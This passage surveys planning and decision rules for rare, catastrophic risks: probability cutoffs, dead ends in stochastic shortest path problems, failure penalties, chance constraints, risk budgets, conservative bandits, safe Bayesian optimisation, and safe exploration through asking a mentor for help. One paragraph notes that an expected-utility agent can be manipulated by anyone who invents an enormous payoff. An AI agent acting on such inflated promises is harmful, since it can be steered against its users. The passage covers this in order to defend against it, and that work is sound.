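The repaired rule still treats probabilities just above and just below the cutoff very differently. With a cutoff of 0.01, a planner would choose a 0.0101 chance of saving one life over a 0.0099 chance of saving a billion. The planner would also accept a 0.0099 chance of killing a billion people to avoid a 0.0101 chance of killing one. This is a strong objection to using such a rule for large losses, whatever its merits for large gains.

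### One choice at a time or all together

Whether a planner using a cutoff accepts a risk can depend on how many choices the planner considers at once. Carlsmith points out that a small probability is often a series of larger ones. Suppose you would give up saving one life for a coin flip that saves two or nobody, then give up saving two for a flip that saves four or nobody, and so on. Seven such flips give you a 0.8% chance of saving 128 people. With a cutoff of 1%, you would ignore that chance and reject the whole series in advance, even though you would accept each flip when it came. If the first flip came up heads, the chance would rise to 1.6%, which is above the cutoff.

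Critics of cutoffs also imagine an asteroid on course to destroy the Earth. A billion people can each launch a missile with a one-in-a-billion chance of deflecting it. If everyone ignores chances below one in 100 million, nobody launches, even though launching all the missiles would have about a 63% chance of deflecting the asteroid, assuming they succeed or fail independently.

A defender of the cutoff could apply it to everybody's missiles together. That gives the right answer here, but someone has to decide which choices to group. If a planner groups enough of its choices, almost any small risk will rise above the cutoff, but if it considers each one separately, it may ignore a danger that is nearly certain over its lifetime.

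Defenders have a better reply when the probabilities are guesses. Nobody has evidence to distinguish a one-in-a-billion chance that the stranger will pay from a one-in-ten-billion chance, or from no chance at all. You have about as much reason to think another stranger will reward you for keeping your wallet. The chance that the first stranger is telling the truth should also fall as his promise grows. If you would give a promise of $1,000 a one-in-10,000 chance and a promise of $1 million a one-in-100-million chance, the expected payment falls from 10 cents to 1 cent, so the larger promise gives you less reason to hand over your wallet.

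This defence depends on the quality of the evidence, not the size of the probability, so it gives no reason to ignore a one-in-a-million chance in a fair lottery, where the odds are known. It also doesn't always justify rounding a guess down to zero. If engineers could say only that each missile's chance was between zero and one in 900 million, they should use a figure above zero, because launching too few missiles could end human life, while launching too many would waste some money.

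*Bounding the Long Tail* (2026) proposes building these defences into AI agents, because anyone who can invent an enormous payoff could otherwise manipulate an agent that maximises expected utility. The proposal combines an upper limit on utility, well-calibrated initial probabilities and a cutoff that depends on the context. The upper limit would stop the stranger from gaining by raising his offer. The cutoff needs more care, because an agent that applied it to each action separately could be led through a long series of steps, each with a risk small enough to ignore.

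## Planning when every route may fail

An agent that judges each step separately can miss the danger of the whole route, so it needs to compare complete routes. The standard model for this is the stochastic shortest path problem. It consists of states (such as the places where a rover might be), the actions available in each state, the cost of each action, the probability that each action leads to each state, and one or more goal states where the process ends. A solution is a policy that reaches a goal state at the lowest expected total cost.

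The planner doesn't have to examine every policy separately, because the lowest cost from each state satisfies an equation:

lowest cost from here = minimum over actions of (cost of the action + average lowest cost from the next state)

Suppose a rover at the foot of a ridge can drive around it in 5 hours. It can also try a direct climb, which takes 2 hours and works half the time, and otherwise ends with the rover back at the start. If it retries the climb until it succeeds, its average time x satisfies x = 2 + 0.5x, so x is 4 hours and the planner should choose the climb. For larger problems, value iteration starts with a guess for each state and repeatedly updates the guesses with equations of this kind until they stop changing much.

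### Why the lowest expected cost stops working

The model requires a policy that is certain to reach the goal eventually from every state. Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, studied what happens without one. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a general model of this kind.)

Suppose the rover might slide into a pit instead of back to the start. In the pit, every action takes an hour and leaves the rover where it is. The expected time to reach the goal from the pit would have to equal itself plus one hour, which is impossible for a finite number, and value iteration adds an hour to its estimate on every pass and never converges. Any route that might end in the pit also has an infinite expected time, because even a one-in-a-million chance of an infinite time makes the average infinite. If every route carries some such chance, a route that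 fails once in a million attempts has the same expected time as one that fails nine times in ten.

Kolobov and his co-authors distinguish three classes of problem with dead ends:

| Class | Dead ends | How the planner compares policies |
|---|---|---|
| SSPADE | Avoidable from the starting point | Lowest expected cost |
| fSSPUDE | Unavoidable, with a finite penalty | Lowest expected cost, including the penalty |
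| iSSPUDE | Unavoidable, with an infinite penalty | Highest chance of success, then lowest cost |

When dead ends are avoidable, at least one policy has a finite cost, so the planner can still look for the one with the lowest cost. Value iteration over the whole map never finishes, because the cost estimates for the dead ends keep growing. A search that begins at the starting point with estimates that are too low can finish, provided it doesn't require the dead ends' estimates to settle. It stops exploring the dead ends because their estimated costs keep growing.

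When dead ends are unavoidable, the planner needs another rule.

### Requiring a minimum chance of success

Goldman and Boddy's epsilon-safe planning requires a plan to have at least a 1 − ε chance of success. It ignores costs, so it avoids infinite average costs. Their program builds the plan as a tree that branches wherever an action has several possible outcomes. It calculates the chance of success by multiplying the probabilities along each branch that reaches the goal and adding the results. It works on the most probable unfinished branch next and stops once the total reaches 1 − ε.

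Multiplying is correct only if the outcomes are independent. In an example from Goldman and Boddy, a skier can try the road to one resort and, if it is blocked, the road to another. The probability of a blizzard is 0.1. Each road is clear with probability 0.1 in a blizzard and 0.999 otherwise, so each is blocked about 9.1% of the time. A planner that treated the roads as independent would calculate a 0.8% chance that both are blocked. The real chance is 8.1%, because a blizzard usually blocks both. If ε were 0.05, that planner would accept a plan that fails more often than the user allows.

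Adding the blizzard to the model fixes this. The planner can then work out that if the first road is blocked, the second has only an 11% chance of being clear. The skier might do better to fly to Switzerland, or to listen to the weather forecast before leaving home.

Even with correct probabilities, the rule gives no reason to prefer an acceptable plan that uses fewer resources to one that uses more. Like BURIDAN's threshold, it can also leave the planner with no plan.

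### Choosing the route most likely to succeed

A planner can instead maximise its chance of reaching the goal and use cost only to break ties. Kolobov and colleagues propose this for cases such as climbing Mount Everest, where people may regard the cost of a fatal accident as infinite. The calculation has three steps:

1. Find the highest possible chance of success from every state.
2. Discard every action that would lower that chance.
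3. Among the remaining actions, find the policy with the lowest expected cost over the runs that succeed.

In the last step, the planner adjusts the probabilities to describe only successful runs. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to state A, which has a 0.9 chance of success, or state B, which has a 0.3 chance. The overall chance is 0.6. If the run succeeds, the probability that it went through A is 0.5 × 0.9 / 0.6 = 0.75. The planner therefore gives the costs from A three times as much weight as those from B.

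This averaging leaves out the cost of failed runs. Suppose two routes each succeed half the time. One costs $10 if it succeeds and $1,000 if it fails, while the other always costs $20. The planner picks the first because it averages only the successful runs. *Efficient Solutions for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems with Dead Ends* proposes a tie-breaker that also counts what the planner spends before it reaches a dead end. The first route then costs $505 on average, so the planner picks the second.

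A better tie-breaker doesn't help when one route is slightly more likely to succeed but takes far more steps. Freire and Delgado (2017), in *GUBS*, describe a person who wants to cross a river above a waterfall and can either walk upstream and swim or walk to a bridge. In the version they tested, the river area is 5 squares wide and 100 long, and the trip over the bridge takes 201 steps. If the current carries a swimmer downstream on 40% of moves, a person who first walks 18 squares upstream would need about 41 steps on average and would go over the waterfall about twice in a million attempts. The maximum-probability rule still selects the bridge.

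The same problem affects searches that may find nothing. *Path Planning for Minimizing the Expected Cost until Success* (Muralidharan and Mostofi, 2018) considers a Mars rover looking for something such as water. If no site is certain to have it, the expected cost until success is undefined. The paper therefore looks for the path with the lowest expected cost among those that visit every site with any chance of success. Suppose one site is 1 km away with a 10% chance, and another is 3 km away in the opposite direction with an 80% chance. The rover stops when it finds water or has visited every site. It travels 4.6 km on average if it visits the nearer site first, and 3.8 km if it visits the farther one first. If there is also a third site, 500 km beyond the nearer one, with a 1% chance, visiting it last raises the average distance to 93.8 km and the chance of finding water from 82% to 82.18%.

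In Kolobov and his co-authors' Everest example, turning back safely is a dead end for climbers who get only one attempt, just like dying on the mountain, because either way they can no longer reach the summit. A planner that maximises the chance of reaching the summit would choose to continue even with a 1% chance of success and a 99% chance of death. Maximising the chance of success is the same as minimising the chance of death only if every failure is a death.

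### Paying a penalty and giving up

With a finite penalty D for failure, expected costs are finite again. The obvious version charges the planner D when it enters a dead end and then ends the process. Kolobov and colleagues show that this can make a state look worse than a dead end even though it still offers some hope. Suppose the only action in a state costs ε(D + 1), where ε is now just a small number. The action reaches the goal with probability ε and otherwise leads to a dead end. The expected cost is:

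ε(D + 1) + (1 − ε)D = D + ε

With D at 100 and ε at 0.01, this comes to 100.01, compared with 100 for a dead end. A larger penalty doesn't help, because the state's total is always ε higher than a dead end's.

They therefore let the planner give up. Wherever the expected cost of continuing is D or more, it pays D and stops:

cost from here = the smaller of D and the expected cost of continuing

This is equivalent to giving every state an action that ends the process at cost D. Every state now has a guaranteed way to finish, so existing methods for stochastic shortest paths work again. In the example above, the planner gives up because the attempt costs slightly more than the goal is worth.

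D therefore represents the value of reaching the goal. Kolobov and his co-authors illustrate this with a music fan who remembers, on the day of a concert in another city, that she has a ticket. Suppose the concert is worth $400 to her. A private jet costs $5,000 and will almost certainly get her there, so a planner that maximised her chance of arriving would hire it. An ordinary flight costs $300, but she has a 20% chance of missing her connection and the concert. The flight's expected cost is $300 + 0.2 × $400 = $380, which is less than the $400 she would lose by staying at home, so she should take it. If the chance of missing the connection were 30%, the expected cost would be $420 and she should stay at home.

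She can reconsider at every stage. If she misses the connection and finds a last-minute seat for $100 that gives her a 30% chance of arriving in time, the expected cost of continuing is 100 + 0.7 × 400 = $380, so she should buy it. If the seat costs $150, she should give up.

The choice of D can completely change the policy. In another example from Kolobov and colleagues, a safe action costs 3 and always reaches the goal, while a risky one costs 1 and reaches it half the time.

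| Penalty D | Best choice | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2 | Give up | 0 |
| Between 2 and 4 | Risky action | 0.5 |
| Above 4 | Safe action | 1 |

At exactly 4, both actions have an expected cost of 3. A planner that compares only expected costs could choose either, although one always succeeds and the other fails half the time.

Kolobov and his co-authors prove that, for every problem, any finite penalty above some threshold leads to the same policies as an infinite one. They know of no principled way to find this threshold, but say that a large enough number is usually easy to guess. They tested this on 21 planning-competition problems about driving and stacking blocks that can explode. A penalty of 500 gave the right policy on all 21, and the program found it at least ten times faster than with the maximum-probability method. Raising the penalty to 500 million changed the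 running time by at most a factor of 1.5. Much of the speed came from methods that recognised dead ends early, and the program was orders of magnitude slower without them.

These are good results for a planner that must quickly find the policy most likely to succeed. But a penalty that works for one problem may fail on another. Freire and Delgado compare a policy that succeeds with probability 0.9 at a cost of 1,000 with one that succeeds with probability 0.89 at a cost of 1. If each policy costs the same whether or not it succeeds, the planner chooses the first only when the penalty is above 99,900. If the first policy cost a million, the penalty would have to be about 100 million.

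### Limiting the chance of failure

Someone responsible for a mission may want to set the acceptable chance of failure directly. A penalty doesn't allow this, as Tech Briefs notes in its account of work by Masahiro Ono and Yoshiaki Kuwata for NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. The planner can calculate a policy's chance of failure only after choosing a penalty and working out the policy.

Otsubo (2024), in *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability*, instead looks for the shortest plan that fails with probability at most ε. This keeps the minimum safety requirement from epsilon-safe planning but also ranks the acceptable plans by length. The person at the river could use a limit of one in 100,000 and cross in about 41 steps instead of 201.

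But this planner gains nothing by failing less often than the limit allows. *α-MCMP* (2023) describes a similar rule, under which the planner must achieve a fraction α of the highest possible chance of success at the lowest average cost. Suppose one route costs 101 and always works, while another costs 100 and works 95% of the time. With α at 0.95, the cheapest policy is to take the certain route 95% of the time and otherwise give up before starting, even though the planner could always reach the goal. This lowers the average cost to 95.95.

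### The rover under each rule

The choice between the stranded rover's slow route and the slope depends on which of these rules the planner uses. Arriving is worth 100 points, and losing the rover on ice subtracts 150. The table is for a planner that doesn't choose between the options at random.

| Rule | Choice |
|---|---|
| Success with probability at least 0.5 | Neither route |
| Success with probability at least 0.25 | Slope |
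| Highest chance of success | Slope |
| Penalty of 100 for not arriving, whatever the reason | Slope |
| Lowest cost with at most a 0.75 chance of not arriving | Slope |
| At most a 0.1 chance of losing the rover, then highest expected value | Slow route |
| Highest expected value, with the loss included | Slow route |

The penalty rule chooses the slope because it applies the same penalty whether the rover fails harmlessly on soft ground or is lost on ice. With a penalty of 100, the slow route totals 5 + 0.92 × 100 = 97, the slope totals 10 + 0.7 × 100 = 80, and giving up totals 100. Changing the penalty never makes the planner choose the slow route. It gives up if the penalty is below about 33 and climbs the slope if the penalty is higher.

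A separate penalty L for losing the rover solves this problem. The slope is then worth 0.3 × 100 − 10 − 0.2L = 20 − 0.2L, and the slow route is still worth 3. The slope is better only if L is below 85. The actual loss is 150, so the slow route is better.

The limits on success have the same weakness as the penalty. If an engineer lowers the threshold from 0.5 to 0.25 so that the rover can act, the planner goes from doing nothing to choosing the most dangerous option available, even though the slope is no safer than before.

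Lowering the threshold doesn't always have this effect, because if the safer route also had the better chance of success, it would pass first. But a route's chance of success doesn't indicate how bad its failures are, so anyone who lowers a certainty threshold should also limit the risk of the failures that matter.

A risk limit isn't enough by itself either. Stopping satisfies a limit on the risk of losing the rover and has zero cost, so a planner that only minimised cost would stop. The planner takes the slow route because it also counts the 100 points for arriving.

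### The price behind a limit

A hard limit on failure implies a price for it. *Strong Duality and Dual Ascent Approach to Continuous-Time Chance-Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025) shows the usual conversion. If Δ is the highest permitted chance of failure, the planner minimises:

expected cost + η × (chance of failure − Δ)

The number η, called a Lagrange multiplier, is the penalty per unit of failure probability. The planner tries a higher η if its policy fails too often and a lower one if the policy is safer than it needs to be.

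This also makes long plans easier to calculate. In *Chance-Constrained Dynamic Programming with Application to Risk-Aware Robotic Space Exploration*, Ono, Pavone and colleagues limit the chance of failing at any point in a mission. Ordinary planning methods add up costs step by step, so they can't directly handle a limit on the whole mission. But if each step scores 1 when the mission first fails there and 0 otherwise, the average total score equals the chance of failure. The planner can then multiply each step's score by the penalty for failure and add the result to that step's cost.

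Suppose the rover's engineer removes the 150-point penalty and instead limits the chance of losing the rover to 0.1. The slope is now worth 20 points and the slow route 3. The slope has a 0.2 chance of losing the rover, so it breaks the limit. But if the planner can choose between the routes by tossing a coin, the overall chance of loss is exactly 0.1, and the average result rises from 3 to 11.5.

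The penalty that corresponds to this policy is 85, which makes the two routes equally good. Below 85, the planner always climbs, and above it, the planner always takes the slow route. At exactly 85, any mixture of the two routes has the same value, so the planner needs the limit to determine that it should toss a coin.

*Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (2023) shows that limiting risk and penalizing it give the same best value if the planner can mix policies at random in this way. Otherwise, the two values may differ. For the rover, the calculation with a penalty still gives 11.5, but the best single route within the limit is worth only 3. Otsubo's optimal policies are also random mixtures of this kind.

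An engineer may reasonably object to tossing a coin when a valuable rover is at stake. With the 150-point loss included, the coin toss has an average value of −3.5, which is worse than the slow route. It looked good only because the planner applied no penalty to risks up to 0.1. The engineer can avoid this by keeping the penalty for losing the rover and adding the risk limit to it.

A limit and a fixed charge also lead to different choices when the stakes change. If the goal were worth 1,000 points, the slope would be worth 260 with the 150-point charge, and the slow route 75. A planner with that charge would accept the 20% risk, while one with a 0.1 limit would still reject it unless it could mix the routes. The charge implied by the limit would rise from 85 points to 1,075. *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2023) interprets the multiplier as a measure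 of how hard the limit is to meet. In the rover example, the multiplier also measures how many points the engineer gives up to make losing the rover less likely.

A fixed penalty for failure is therefore better if an organisation wants to treat the same loss consistently across missions. A risk limit is better if it has promised somebody that the risk will stay below a certain level, or if it doesn't trust its estimate of what success is worth. The organisation should still check what penalty the limit implies. If engineers would give up at most 150 points to save a rover, a limit that implies a penalty of 1,075 points is probably too strict.

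### Trading success against cost

Freire and Delgado's own proposal is to give each possible run a utility and choose the policy with the highest average. They call it GUBS, for Goals with Utility-Based Semantics:

utility = u(total cost) + K if the run reaches the goal

The function u falls as costs rise but stays between fixed limits. In the experiments, it is e^(−0.1C) for a total cost of C, so it falls from 1 towards 0. K is the additional utility of reaching the goal. If K is greater than the gap between u's limits, any run that succeeds is better than any run that fails, regardless of their costs.

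This doesn't mean that the planner always chooses the policy most likely to succeed. If u ranges from 0 to 1, it may prefer a policy with a lower chance of success, but only if:

lower chance / higher chance > K / (1 + K)

With K at 1, the planner might accept a policy that is just over half as likely to succeed as the most reliable one, if its cost is low enough. With K above 89, it would never choose the policy with a 0.89 chance over the one with a 0.9 chance. Unlike the penalty D, this value of K works whatever the policies cost. Someone who wants to keep at least 95% of the best possible chance of success can set K to 19.

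In the river experiments, K = 1 guaranteed only a 50% chance of crossing, but the planner's actual chance was above 96% at every strength of current. It took the bridge only when the current was strongest. With that current, GUBS gave a lower chance of success than the penalty method for the same cost. Freire and Delgado attribute this to the risk aversion in their utility function, and functions with less risk aversion did better.

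A GUBS planner's choices can depend on the cost it has already accumulated. Suppose K is 1 and the planner can take a sure route of 20 more steps or a risky one of 5 more steps. The risky route reaches the goal 90% of the time and otherwise traps the planner, which then accumulates cost forever. At the start, the risky route has the higher utility, 1.45 against 1.14. Once the planner has taken about 14 steps, the sure route becomes better, and after 30 steps its utility is 1.01 against 0.93.

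By contrast, past losses don't change the threshold for a single decision when every point has the same value. The GUBS planner's behaviour makes sense if each further step matters less as the total grows. For example, one more day may hardly matter to a project that is already a year late. If every step uses the same amount of money or fuel, there is no good reason for the planner's choice to change.

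This dependence makes the policies harder to compute, because the planner needs an instruction for each combination of state and past spending. *An Exact Algorithm to Make a Trade-Off between Cost and Probability* gives a method for computing these policies. In *Arbitrary trade-offs between cost and probability-to-goal and heuristic search algorithm*, Crispino (2023) compares that method with a later one that searches selectively. The later method can do better on very large problems or with good initial estimates, but the earlier, simpler one can be better on other problems.

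GUBS doesn't automatically protect the rover. With Freire and Delgado's utility function and a cost of 150 for losing the rover, the planner stops if K is below about 2.35 and climbs the slope if K is higher. It never takes the slow route. The function is almost flat at high costs, so losing the rover counts as hardly worse than any other large cost.

With a gentler function, e^(−0.001C), and K at 0.1, the planner does select the slow route. These settings nearly reproduce the rover's original points, but they no longer guarantee that every success is better than every failure. That guarantee is unsuitable here because it would make arriving at any cost better than stopping safely. Wellman and Doyle, in *Preferential Semantics for Goals*, argue that goals alone are not enough to choose actions. According to Freire and Delgado, Wellman and Doyle's theory requires only that success be better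 than failure at the same cost. For the rover, this means that K only has to be above zero, so the engineer can set it according to what arriving is worth.

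## Limiting the total risk of repeated attempts

A penalty or risk limit that suits one mission may not keep a rover safe over many. An attempt with a 1% chance of ruin sounds fairly safe. But if the rover makes a hundred such attempts, and they are independent, the chance that at least one of them ruins it is:

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63

A planner that only checks whether the risk of each attempt is within a 1% limit approves all hundred of them. To keep the total risk at 5%, it can allow only about 0.05% per attempt, and even that limit is too high if the attempts continue well beyond a hundred.

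| Number of attempts | Total risk at 1% each | Total risk at 0.05% each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 63% | 4.9% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 39% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 99.3% |

If nobody knows how many attempts there will be, the planner can shrink the risk allowance each time. If the first attempt gets 2.5% and each later attempt gets half the previous allowance, the total never exceeds 5%. But the tenth attempt gets less than 0.005%, so the planner soon has to reject almost every risky option.

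### Dividing a risk budget

A risk budget is the highest total probability of ruin that a planner may accept over a series of attempts. Planners usually divide it among the attempts using Boole's inequality, by which the chance of at least one of several events is never more than the sum of their separate chances. If the allowances for each attempt add up to 5%, the total risk is at most 5%, whether or not the failures are related. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) uses the inequality to replace one limit on a course of action with a separate limit on each part.

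The simplest way to divide the risk budget is to give every attempt the same allowance. This saves the planner from optimising each allowance, but *Chance-Constrained Nonlinear Covariance Control via Robust Linearization Remainder Bounds* (2026) notes that it is more cautious than the best division. Suppose a rover has a total risk budget of 5% for eleven attempts. Ten of them each have a 0.1% chance of ruin, and the most valuable one has a 4% chance. All eleven fit within the budget, but an equal split allows about 0.45% each and rules out the most valuable one.

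*Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (Ono, Williams and Blackmore, 2014) illustrates a better way to divide the risk with a racing car that is allowed at most a 0.1% chance of hitting a wall. A good driver passes close to the wall at the corner, where this shortens the route, and stays well away from it on the straight, where being close would save no time. The planner should similarly take its risk where it gains the most.

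The total risk can be well below the sum of the allowances if failures tend to happen together. For a hundred attempts at 0.05% each:

| How the failures are related | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|
| No two can happen together | 5% |
| Independent | 4.9% |
| All happen together or not at all | 0.05% |

Ono and colleagues think most practical problems are closer to the first case than the last, so adding up the risks usually wastes little of the budget.

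An error that affects every estimate is a more serious problem. Suppose the planner believes each attempt has a 0.05% risk, but there is a 10% chance that its model is wrong and the real figure is 1%. Over a hundred attempts, the chance of ruin is 0.9 × 4.9% + 0.1 × 63% = 10.7%, about twice the budget. The average risk across the two possibilities is 0.145% per attempt, so a planner that allowed for the possible error would stop after 34 attempts.

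*CENTRY* (2026), which describes a system for monitoring AI risks, accounts for such errors by subtracting the largest possible error in the estimates from each step's allowance. If the allowance is 0.05% and the estimates could be wrong by 0.02 percentage points, the planner may take only steps with an estimated risk of 0.03% or less. If they could be wrong by 0.1 points, the planner can't take any step. Such accuracy is hard to establish, because checking an estimate of 0.05% against experience takes thousands of attempts.

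The planner also has to track how much of the budget it has used. If it gives itself a fresh 5% budget after every hundred attempts it survives, its chance of ruin over ten such rounds is 40%. Risks it has already survived still count because the budget limits the risk of the whole series, even though past losses don't change the threshold for the next decision. A planner that uses a fixed penalty for ruin instead doesn't need to keep count, as long as the penalty includes everything it would have gained from later attempts.

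### The average of the worst cases

A risk limit controls how often a serious loss happens, but not how serious it is. Conditional value at risk is the average loss in the worst cases, such as the worst 5%. The table compares three routes that lose nothing when they succeed.

| Route | Possible losses | Chance of losing 100 or more | Average loss in the worst 5% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 (probability 0.05) | 5% | 100 |
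| B | 100 (0.04) or 1,000 (0.01) | 5% | 280 |
| C | 100 (0.1) | 10% | 100 |

Route B's conditional value at risk is (0.04 × 100 + 0.01 × 1,000) / 0.05 = 280. A planner with a 5% limit on the chance of losing 100 or more would accept both A and B, although B can lose ten times as much. A limit of 150 on conditional value at risk would rule out B. But it would allow C, which fails twice as often as A, because the worst 5% of cases are equally bad on A and C. A planner that cares about both how often it fails and how badly needs both limits.

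The two limits can also lead to opposite choices over a series of attempts. Suppose a planner makes a hundred attempts, each with a 1% chance of losing 100 points.

| How the failures are related | Chance of any loss | Average total loss | Average total loss in the worst 5% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 63% | 100 | 345 |
| All happen together or not at all | 1% | 100 | 2,000 |

A planner that looks only at the chance of a loss would prefer to make all its attempts depend on the same thing, such as one bridge or one supplier. Conditional value at risk measures how much it could lose at once by doing this.

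The measure adds no information beyond the chance of ruin when ruin is the only possible loss and always has the same size. As long as the chance of ruin is below 5%, the average of the worst 5% of outcomes is then that chance multiplied by a constant. The measure is also hard to estimate. A planner with records of a hundred attempts has only five cases in its worst 5%, and these probably don't include a disaster that happens once in a thousand attempts.

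### Exploring while staying close to a baseline

Planners also need to limit the cost of exploration when no single failure would be serious. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, consider a company that wants to try new strategies but has to keep its revenue above a baseline the whole time, not just by some final date. (A bandit problem is one in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown rewards.) *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives the usual form of the requirement, which has to hold after every round t:

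total expected reward so far ≥ (1 − α) × t × baseline reward per round

Here α is the share of the baseline that the company is willing to give up. Suppose its usual strategy earns 10 points a day and α is 0.1. Each ordinary day earns 10 points and raises the requirement by 9, so the company saves 1 point for experiments. A day on a new strategy might earn nothing, which would use up 9 saved points, so the company can try one after nine ordinary days. If α were 0.01, it would have to wait 99 days.

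In each round, the algorithms find the most promising option and assume that it will earn the lowest reward consistent with the evidence so far. If the total reward would still meet the requirement, they try that option, and otherwise they use the baseline. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020) reports that one of these algorithms often uses the baseline for a very long time before it explores. Such algorithms can also miss a third option that is less promising but safe enough to try at once.

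Wu and colleagues prove upper limits on their method's regret, and show that no method could do much better when each option's rewards follow a fixed distribution. The usual guarantees assume that the agent knows what the baseline earns, although *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) extends its method to an unknown baseline. These guarantees also cover only expected rewards, so a company could meet the requirement in expectation but, through bad luck, earn less than the required revenue. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) applies the requirement to the rewards the agent actually receives.

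None of this protects the company from ruin. After 1,000 ordinary days, it has saved enough to try an option that could lose 991 points in one day. The requirement permits the attempt even if that loss would close the company, because the theory assumes that the same options will be available afterwards.

A deadline can keep the company from ever finding its best strategy. If α is 0.01 and the project ends after 50 days, the company never tries a strategy that might earn nothing, even if that strategy would have earned 20 points a day. Under the stricter rule in *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026), every round's expected reward must reach the required share of the baseline, so the company can't save up for an experiment at all. It can try a doubtful strategy only after results from similar strategies give it enough evidence that the new one will earn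 at least 9 points.

### Expanding outward from safe actions

Safe Bayesian optimisation applies a safety limit to every trial and uses the results to learn about similar untried actions. Suppose an engineer is tuning one setting on a drone's controller. Each value of the setting has an unknown safety score, and the drone may crash if the score is below zero. The engineer starts with at least one value she knows is safe. After each flight, a statistical model called a Gaussian process estimates the score of every value and gives a range of plausible scores for each.

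*Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) extends the set of safe settings by assuming a limit L on how fast the score can change. An untested setting counts as safe if, for some setting already in the safe set:

lowest plausible score there − L × distance ≥ 0

If setting 3 has a score of at least 4 and L is 2, every setting from 1 to 5 is safe. The engineer can then test setting 5. If its score is at least 1, the safe range extends to 5.5.

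*Efficient safe learning for controller tuning with experimental validation* (2023) explains that SafeOpt, the best-known method of this kind, chooses its tests from safe settings that might be the best and those that might reveal more safe ones, called expanders. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) shows that a search for the best setting can stop extending the safe range before the range includes the best safe setting, but a search that only extends the range can waste many tests near its edge.

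If the assumptions hold, every test is safe with high probability. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* also proves that the safe set must grow after a limited number of tests unless it can't grow any further. But the engineer may never find the best setting. If setting 9 is the best and is safe, but every setting between 6 and 7 would crash the drone, she will never reach it, because she can't collect evidence from those settings.

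If the score can really change by 4 per unit rather than 2, setting 5 could score −4 and the first test could crash the drone. If the engineer cautiously assumes L is 8, she can start only with settings from 2.5 to 3.5. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) treats a setting as safe if the model's lowest plausible value for its score is high enough. She then doesn't have to choose L, but safety depends on the model's ranges being right.

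A rover also has to travel to the places it tests, and it might reach a ledge where it is safe but unable to leave. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) therefore counts a place as safe only if the rover can also get there and back safely. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) extends this to actions with random results. It keeps one set of places that are safe under pessimistic assumptions and another that might be safe under optimistic ones, and the agent must be able to return from either set to the region it already knows.

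These methods suit an engineer who wants to improve a working controller, but a planner whose options all look dangerous has no safe action to start from.

### Why an agent that tries everything risks destruction

An agent might instead explore until it is sure to find the best behaviour. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) considers agents guaranteed to eventually act optimally in every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. "Optimally" here means as well as possible from the agent's current position, so an agent stuck in a trap still counts as optimal if it does the best it can there.

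Even this weak guarantee forces the agent to keep trying everything. Suppose a rover regularly comes to a frozen lake.

1. Suppose the rover tries crossing the lake n times, gets nothing useful from it, and never tries again.
2. In some possible environment, everything so far would have been exactly the same, but the next crossing would lead to the highest possible reward forever.
3. The rover never makes that crossing, so in that environment it would never become optimal.
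4. A rover with the guarantee must therefore keep crossing, however many times it has tried before.
5. If each crossing has at least a probability ε of destroying the rover, its chance of surviving n crossings is at most (1 − ε)^n, which falls towards zero.

The rover can avoid destruction only if it stops getting chances to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call this incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose many of its abilities before it could no longer destroy itself. They accept that the word doesn't fit a chess program, which never had that ability. They prove that, with probability 1, the agent will be either destroyed or incapacitated.

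The proof assumes that no course of action in the real environment earns nearly the highest reward forever, because an agent that found one could stop exploring and still be optimal. For agents that become optimal only on average over time, Cohen and his co-authors prove a slightly weaker result, which covers dangers that the agent could cause on a regular share of its steps.

The theorem doesn't say when the agent will be destroyed, and it doesn't apply to every agent that explores. An agent avoids it by giving up the guarantee. In one of their examples, an agent can take a steady reward of 0.5 or try a button that pays 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on. The agent gives a probability of 0.5 to the button never paying. At the start, one try raises its expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875, so it should explore. If it tries the button at step 100 and still gets nothing, the chance that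 the button will never pay rises to 102/103. The value of another try is then at most:

102/103 × 0.45 + 1/103 × 1 ≈ 0.455

(The agent gets 0.45 if it misses one reward of 0.5 and discounts later rewards by 10% a step.) The agent should therefore stop pressing the button, even though it may miss a reward that would have lasted forever.

Cohen and his co-authors propose an agent called Mentee that leaves all its exploration to a mentor, who could be a human. The more Mentee expects to learn from watching the mentor, the more likely it is to hand over control. In the long run, it does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it hands over control falls to zero.

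Mentee was tested on a 10 × 10 grid with traps that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee handed about 6.7% of its steps to the mentor. It earned more than the mentor and more than three agents designed to become optimal, which explored until they fell into traps. The test favoured Mentee, since only Mentee had help from someone who knew where the traps were. Mentee could still destroy itself by misjudging an action when it wasn't exploring.

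### Asking before an irreversible mistake

An agent with no help can't avoid this problem by reasoning better. Suppose it has two untried actions, one of which leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. It can't tell which is which without trying one. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. Its solution is a form of escalation in which the agent asks a mentor what to do in unfamiliar situations.

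Their method builds on *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024). In that model, each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent's chance of surviving the whole series is the product of these probabilities. The goal is for the agent to survive almost as often as the mentor would, while asking the mentor for help on a shrinking share of steps.

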